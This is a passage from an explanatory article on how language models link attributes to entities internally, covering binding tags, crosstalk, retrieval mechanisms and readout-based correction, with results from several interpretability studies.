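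They tested this by editing the activity inside LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion parameters. First they replaced the activity at one country's token with activity from the same position in another text. The model then assigned the new country to the person whose country they had replaced, and its answers about the other person did not change. This shows that the activity at the country's token carries both the country and whatever links it to the person.

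The model could still have been using the tokens' positions in the text to link each person to a country. The researchers tested this by changing the position information that attention uses, so that the two people appeared to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries in the same way produced a slight bias toward whichever country came later, regardless of which person the question was about, and the accuracy measure corrects for that bias.

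Next they swapped the tags themselves. They subtracted the activity at the first country from the activity at the second and averaged the result over 500 texts. The particular countries average out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the activity at the first country and subtracting it from the activity at the second should make the model swap the two countries. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

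| Edit to the activity | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length to both | 97% | 100% |

Swapping the tags on either the entities or the attributes reverses the model's answers, and swapping both restores them. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, since swapping vectors that merely accompanied the pairing would not change the answers this way.

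The tags also transfer fairly well between tasks. For texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and replaced them with tags measured on other tasks. Guessing would give 33 per cent accuracy. Tags from texts of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own tags. Tags from texts about favourite foods gave 80 per cent, and tags from texts about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent. Swapping tags also worked more reliably in larger models.

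In a multiple-choice task that listed the options before the question, a different model instead stored each option's letter directly in the activity at that option's token. This is closer to conjunctive coding, since a single vector represents the letter and the option together.

### Why additive tags need separate tokens

Feng and Steinhardt's tags are simply added to the vectors for the words, and adding is the operation that caused the superposition catastrophe. They work only because the words stay on separate tokens. Let t₁ and t₂ be the tags for the first and second object. For a red square and a blue circle, the four tokens hold

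red + t₁, square + t₁, blue + t₂, circle + t₂.

For a red circle and a blue square, they hold

red + t₁, circle + t₁, blue + t₂, square + t₂.

The two lists differ, because square has t₁ in the first and t₂ in the second. But if a layer adds the four vectors in either list into one, the result is

red + blue + square + circle + 2t₁ + 2t₂.

You can tell from the sum that each tag was used twice, but not which words it was added to. More units or better tags would not fix this. Multiplying each word by its tag before adding, as in role-filler binding, would make the two sums different.

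A transformer multiplies patterns together only when it reads them, using the dot products in attention. Suppose all the patterns have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the model needs to retrieve the colour with tag t₁. The dot product of t₁ with red + t₁ is 1, and with blue + t₂ it is 0. If attention multiplies these scores by five before applying softmax, red + t₁ gets 99.3 per cent of the weight.

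Now suppose the two tags are nearly parallel, with a dot product of 0.9. The scores become 1 and 0.9, and red gets only 62 per cent of the weight. Because of this crosstalk between tags, the model reads out a mixture of red and blue even though every word still has its correct tag. Feng and Steinhardt found the corresponding effect when they replaced a model's tags with ones they chose. Accuracy was close to 50 per cent when the two tags were near each other and consistently high when they were far apart.

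Some sentences put two pairings on one token, so separate vectors can't keep the pairings apart. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) uses texts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Because the model reads from left to right, "food" is the first word at which it can link either person to the food, and it has to link both there. If the vectors at "food" and "drinks" only added up the earlier words of their own sentences, both would contain Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes. A model with only these sums would have to guess what Alice prepares and would be right half the time.

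Qwen3-32B, the smallest model they tested, did barely better than that. Several much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, also regularly made errors. A model could reach 75 per cent accuracy by storing one of the two pairings for each object and guessing the other, so scores up to that level don't count as success. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the two people's tokens can hold the two facts separately. These controls make it unlikely that the models misunderstood the words.

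Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered correctly even with the shared token. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these models may have a more sophisticated way of binding attributes to entities, but they could not examine the activity of these closed models. The result shows that the limit is not inherent to transformers. A layer can compute conjunctions or products before it adds, and these two models may have learned to do something like that.

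Bogdan and Lindsey also found that a token can hold information about two entities without confusing them. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. At the end of each sentence, trained readouts could identify the current character's trait almost perfectly, and usually the previous character's too. The two readouts used nearly unrelated directions, so "the current character is calm" and "the previous character is calm" are separate features. This is like using different features for John as agent and John as patient.

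The model used different copies for different questions. Replacing the activity on the next character's tokens changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?", so the model used the copy of Alice stored there. The same kind of replacement had almost no effect when the question was who the tall character was. For that question, the model used the tall character's own tokens, although the information was also available on the later ones.

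### Finding one entity in a long list

Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to 20 groups of words to study what a model looks for when it retrieves an answer. It tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks.

Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is asked what Tim loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran the model on a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activity at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the model fetched its answer. The model's answer then shows what information the copied activity contained.

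| What the copied activity refers to | Mechanism | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| The second group in the list | Positional | Jam |
| The group that contains Ann | Lexical | Ale |
| The word "pie" itself | Reflexive | Pie |

If the copied activity made no difference, the answer would still be tea.

The reflexive mechanism, which follows a pointer directly to the answer, helps with questions such as "Who loves tea?" Tim comes before "tea" in the text, so the vector for Tim can't record that he loves tea, and a search for a token that combines the two would fail at Tim. The model can instead store a pointer to Tim on the "tea" token, retrieve it when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to Tim.

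To check that the copied activity held a pointer and not the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a word missing from the first. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied the activity from one layer later, after it had retrieved the word.

The positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle of a list of 20 groups it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the position encoded in the activity, and the model chose groups farther away less often. The lexical and reflexive signals, by contrast, each raised the score of a single group.

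They summarized this in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score of i = positional weight × (height at i of a bell curve centred on the indicated position) + lexical weight if i is the lexical group + reflexive weight if i is the reflexive group.

The bell curve can be wider for some positions than for others, and the fitted curve was widest in the middle of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the nine models, and compared the formula's predictions with the probabilities the model gave to each group. They scored the match from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical probabilities). Each group had three words, any of which could be the answer.

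| Version of the formula | Answer is the first word | Answer is the second word | Answer is the third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

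Predicting the model's answers from an exact position alone works worse than treating all groups as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one group. The lexical and reflexive terms also improve predictions in the expected cases. Removing the reflexive term reduces accuracy most when the answer comes first in its group, because a word cannot store information about later words.

These experiments make the three signals point to different groups. In ordinary text they all point to the same group, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal match one of the others, Gemma consistently gave the right answer. The 20 per cent figure therefore measures how much the model relies on position, not its accuracy. An imprecise positional signal does no harm as long as a precise signal corrects it.

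### How training produces the tags

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when such mechanisms appear. In the main task, a network received three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and had to complete the pattern. To test whether the network represented the pattern separately from the tokens, they swapped the average activity for ABA with that for ABB and measured the flip rate, the share of answers that changed to the one the other pattern required.

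The flip rate depended mainly on the variety of the training data:

- With 200 different training examples it was near 0 per cent, and with 100,000 it was 100 per cent.
- With a vocabulary of 50 tokens it was 0 per cent, with 100 it was 5 per cent, and from 500 upwards it was close to 100 per cent.
- With 100 tokens and ten rules in place of two, it rose from 5 to 95 per cent.
- When every token always filled the same role in training, it fell from 98 per cent to near 0.

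The networks trained on 200 examples did not learn the task in general, but those with small vocabularies did. The small-vocabulary networks first reached high accuracy through some shortcut and developed the abstract representation only after much further training. A two-layer transformer trained on 50 tokens had a flip rate of 96 per cent as soon as it mastered the task, while the usual twelve-layer one was still at 0. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

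They repeated the test with a binding task like Feng and Steinhardt's. The network read a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". They swapped the average activity for questions about the first pair with the average for questions about the second, and counted a flip when the network named the other entity's attribute. The flip rate was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100 per cent with larger vocabularies. Five tokens allow at most 800 different sequences, few enough for a large network to memorize.

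The flip rate also fell from 100 to 44 per cent as more tokens kept a fixed role as entity or attribute. This fall is harder to interpret than the one in the pattern task. Knowing that "tall" is always an attribute does not show whether it belongs to Alice or Bob, so the network still had to link each attribute to its entity. It may have learned to do this in a way that depends on familiar tokens keeping their usual roles.

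Li and Webb conclude that data matters and architecture does not, partly because a plain multilayer network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent on both tasks. On the pattern task, with a large vocabulary, it even handled tokens in roles they had never filled in training. The network had no special mechanism for routing information, so these results count against Greff and colleagues' diagnosis, at least for short sequences.

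This result is consistent with the superposition argument. The plain network received each token on its own 64 units, so the words started out separate, as they do in a transformer. If Li and Webb had added the five token vectors together, "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and "Alice tall Bob friendly Bob" would have produced the same input. Each vector also included a pattern for its position, but those patterns would have added up to the same total too. The experiments show that attention is unnecessary when the network has a separate place for each word, but they don't show that it could work without this separation.

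### When the model picks the wrong entity

Lost pairings and crosstalk should produce different errors in a long list. If a model represented only which people and foods were in the text, its wrong answers would be spread evenly over the other foods. If its tags overlapped, its wrong answers would tend to be foods whose tags were similar to the correct food's tag. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments, answers clustered around the indicated position, which fits crosstalk if neighbouring groups have similar tags.

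Their other measurements support this. They trained a readout to identify a group's place in the list from the activity at its tokens. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. One simple explanation is that the places share a limited range of activity, so adding groups puts neighbours closer together, and the end groups are easier to identify because they have neighbours on only one side.

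To separate the effect of list length from that of text length, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences until every text was as long as one with 20 groups. The number of groups still accounted for most of the difference. But 10,000 tokens of filler nearly eliminated the positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and weakened the lexical signal. The researchers suggest that this might explain why language models often overlook material in the middle of a long text.

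Models also confuse similar entities in practical use. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested models that act through tools such as email and calendars. In its overall results, no model chose the wrong tool, but models sent messages to the wrong Alex or rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself. Not all of these errors are crosstalk. One instruction to delete an old launch plan matched several documents, so correct binding alone could not determine which one to delete.

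A model can also answer wrongly when its activity still contains the right pairing. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt gave eight pairs of nouns and actions, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one noun. Accuracy ranged from 11 to 98 per cent. On the questions that each model got wrong, a linear readout trained on the activity at the end of the prompt found the right action about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for a guess among the eight. When they changed only which noun the question mentioned, the readout's answer generally changed to match, so it was not just picking the latest or most prominent action.

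If the readout is always right when the pairing is recoverable and otherwise guesses, the pairing was recoverable in about 22 per cent of the errors. Most of the errors remain unexplained. The models may still have kept the pairing in those cases, because the readout was applied only at the end of the prompt and the pairing could have been present on earlier tokens.

Ravulapalli and colleagues then tried to correct the errors, using six pairs and eight of the models. Whenever the readout's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the model's activity towards the readout's answer, without knowing which was right. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, and from 32 to 75 per cent in the most improved. Random pushes of the same size fixed far fewer errors. The correction also made some right answers wrong, and it barely helped DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, where even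 pushes towards the correct answer fixed only 18 per cent of the errors.

Pairings were harder to recover when they changed. When a later instruction replaced one of the listed actions with another, the readout did little better than guessing on the questions the model got wrong. In one of the smaller models, stating explicitly that the later instruction takes priority did not improve accuracy.
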